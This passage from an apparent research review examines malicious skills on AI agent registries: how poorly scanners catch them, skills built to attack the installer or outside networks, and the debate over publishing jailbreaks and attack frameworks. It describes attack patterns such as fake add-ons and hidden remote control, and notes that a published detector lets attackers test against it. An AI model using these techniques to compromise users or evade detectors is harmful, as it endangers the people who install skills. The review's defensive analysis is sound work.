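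Scanners can agree and still be wrong, and the registry's own ratings aren't an independent check because the model that assigned them had already seen the scanners' results. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security read 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should review, which is a lower threshold than calling it malicious.

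The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged. VirusTotal caught 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed. These rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files still matched an archived copy from March, but they are poor enough that a clean result offers little reassurance.

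User reviews add little screening, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment in June. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector and reports a search of about 150,000 skills across seven registries, with 400 confirmed by hand as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed cases in three registries that already claimed to check for security problems.

### Skills that attack their user and skills that help their user attack others

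Nearly all this screening looks for skills that harm the person who installs them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared coding harnesses, explicitly assume in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that an attacker publishes a skill and an unsuspecting user installs it. In one example, a calculator skill secretly gives its publisher control of the user's computer.

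Researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in sealed-off environments stocked with fake passwords to see which would steal the passwords or contact undisclosed servers. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half from a single publisher. Of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% used a simple trick. They offered an ordinary service but first required the user or agent to install a fake add-on, which did the damage.

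A skill that helps its user break into someone else's network can describe exactly what it does, contain no malware and leave the user's passwords alone. Liu and colleagues' automatic search included a pattern for network scanning, a normal early step in an intrusion, but none of the 157 confirmed skills matched it. They explain that a skill gains little from scanning when it already runs on the victim's computer. Scanning could be much more useful to a skill written to attack outsiders.

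Registries can also refuse skills that harm people other than the installer, and ClawHub sometimes does. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that openly advertised ways to get past websites' bot checks. ClawHub rated it malicious, even though it might not have harmed the person who installed it. Such decisions require a rule about acceptable use, which a virus scanner can't supply.

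Blocking skills by what they can do would remove far too many harmless ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings on two marketplaces and measured capability separately from intent. About seven in ten had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading passwords, but only one in twenty looked like a threat. A skill that backs up a website, for example, needs to run commands and use the network, as an intrusion skill does.

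Reviewers often can't tell from a skill's text whether its use will be legitimate, because a penetration tester and an intruder can follow the same procedure and differ only in whether the network's owner agreed. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) found 705 skills that had passed every ClawHub check but told the agent to do something on the user's computer that many organisations forbid, usually downloading a program and running it immediately. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on whose computer it is, which nobody knows when the skill is published.

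Their company sells a program that checks each command before an agent runs it. In a test with 53 such skills, the agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 cases, and the program stopped it every time. The program can protect an organisation from its own agents, but an intruder would not install it.

Neither remedy reaches skills that people share privately. Taneja and Weber note that many skills come from GitHub, a private collection or a file somebody sent, so no registry scans them. After Liu and colleagues privately reported the 157 skills they had found, the two registries removed all of them. But those registries mostly list files in public repositories elsewhere, and delisting a skill doesn't delete the original or the copies people have already installed.

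### The dispute over publishing

Because removing a published technique works so badly, the decision to publish it matters more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The paper followed a public argument about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI had held back the model's weights in 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news.

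Critics of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 drew their arguments from computer security, where researchers have long published software flaws. They argued that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy rarely works. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

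Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this argument depends on facts that differ between fields. Among attackers, publication helps the moderately capable most, because the most capable could have discovered the technique themselves and the least capable can't use it even after reading it. Open-source attack frameworks fit this pattern fairly well. One group linked to China was building its own framework, and beginners on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors, so ARTEX probably helped attackers between those two levels most.

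The effect of publication on defenders depends mainly on whether they can fix the weakness and how quickly the fix reaches everyone. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, so publication tends to favour defence once the software's maker has had time to act. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and each building's owner had to pay for that separately.

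They concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. Shared techniques vary in how closely they resemble either case. A developer can block a known jailbreak centrally, as one would repair a website, but the underlying weakness remains and someone will find another way in. An attack framework mostly exploits ordinary flaws and weak passwords. These can be fixed, but thousands of separate organisations have to apply the fixes, so their position is closer to that of the building owners.

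Some evidence supports the critics' argument that defenders learn from open tools. Kilo reports that within days of the Claude Code leak, a user had found and fixed a bug that wasted tokens, and a security company had published possible attacks on the harness along with fixes. Kilo, which favours open tools and sells one, concedes that code written in the open from the start benefits more than code that leaks all at once.

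Defensive research can also help attackers. Liu and colleagues published their detection software, so someone writing a malicious skill can test it against the detector before submitting it. Koc and colleagues released their data but left out details that would help people exploit the skills. Both decisions are defensible, since other registries need access to a detector before they can adopt it.

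### Private reports, delayed publication and open release

Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately to whoever can fix it, publish it after a delay, or publish it at once. How long attackers can use the flaw depends on when they learn of it and when the fix is in place:

Days of exposure = day the fix is in place − day attackers learn of the flaw

A result below zero counts as zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 20 days to block a new jailbreak on its hosted model, and the block takes effect everywhere at once. Suppose also that a software company needs 14 days to write a patch, its customers take another 30 to install it, and attackers work out the flaw from the patch as soon as it appears, as exploit_agent was built to do. The last column assumes that nobody ever repairs the system.

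| Choice | Jailbreak on a hosted model | Software flaw | System nobody repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 days | 44 days | Exposed from day 0 |
| Publish after 30 days | None | 30 days | Exposed from day 30 |
| Report privately, never publish | None | 30 days | Exposed only if attackers find the flaw themselves |

Delaying publication eliminates the exposure for the jailbreak. For the software flaw, it shortens the exposure by 14 days, but waiting until after the patch is released doesn't shorten it further, because the patch already reveals the flaw. For the neglected system, delay only postpones the danger by a month.

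The table assumes that a developer works equally fast whether or not a jailbreak is public, but a developer may work more slowly on a private report. If it takes 90 days to fix a privately reported jailbreak, and attackers discover the jailbreak themselves on day 10, the exposure lasts 80 days. Publishing at once would have limited the exposure to 20 days. The main argument for delaying publication rather than never publishing is that a deadline keeps some pressure on the developer while still giving it a head start. Private reporting also requires a contact who can receive the report, which outsiders who find jailbreaks often lack.

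A new attack framework doesn't correspond to one flaw that one company can fix, so the nearest equivalent to a private report is to give the framework to vetted defenders first. They can then test their own systems before anyone else has it. CyberStrikeAI was instead released openly and later limited to verified customers, by which time the existing forks could no longer be restricted.

Researchers can also publish less. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between general findings, detailed results, code and easy-to-use tools, and note that less capable attackers depend on the tools. A paper that describes how a framework divides up its work, but leaves out the software, would give defenders much of what they need to recognise the framework. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that others often build the missing tools afterwards. Coding agents have since made that much quicker, so withholding the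 code probably delays attackers less now than it did then.

Researchers sometimes justify publishing a technique by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because if everyone follows it, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers choose the policy they would want their whole field to adopt. For a jailbreak that one company can block, that would usually mean a private report with a deadline. The policy is much harder to choose for a penetration-testing tool that thousands of legitimate testers would use, when many of the systems it could break into are unmaintained.
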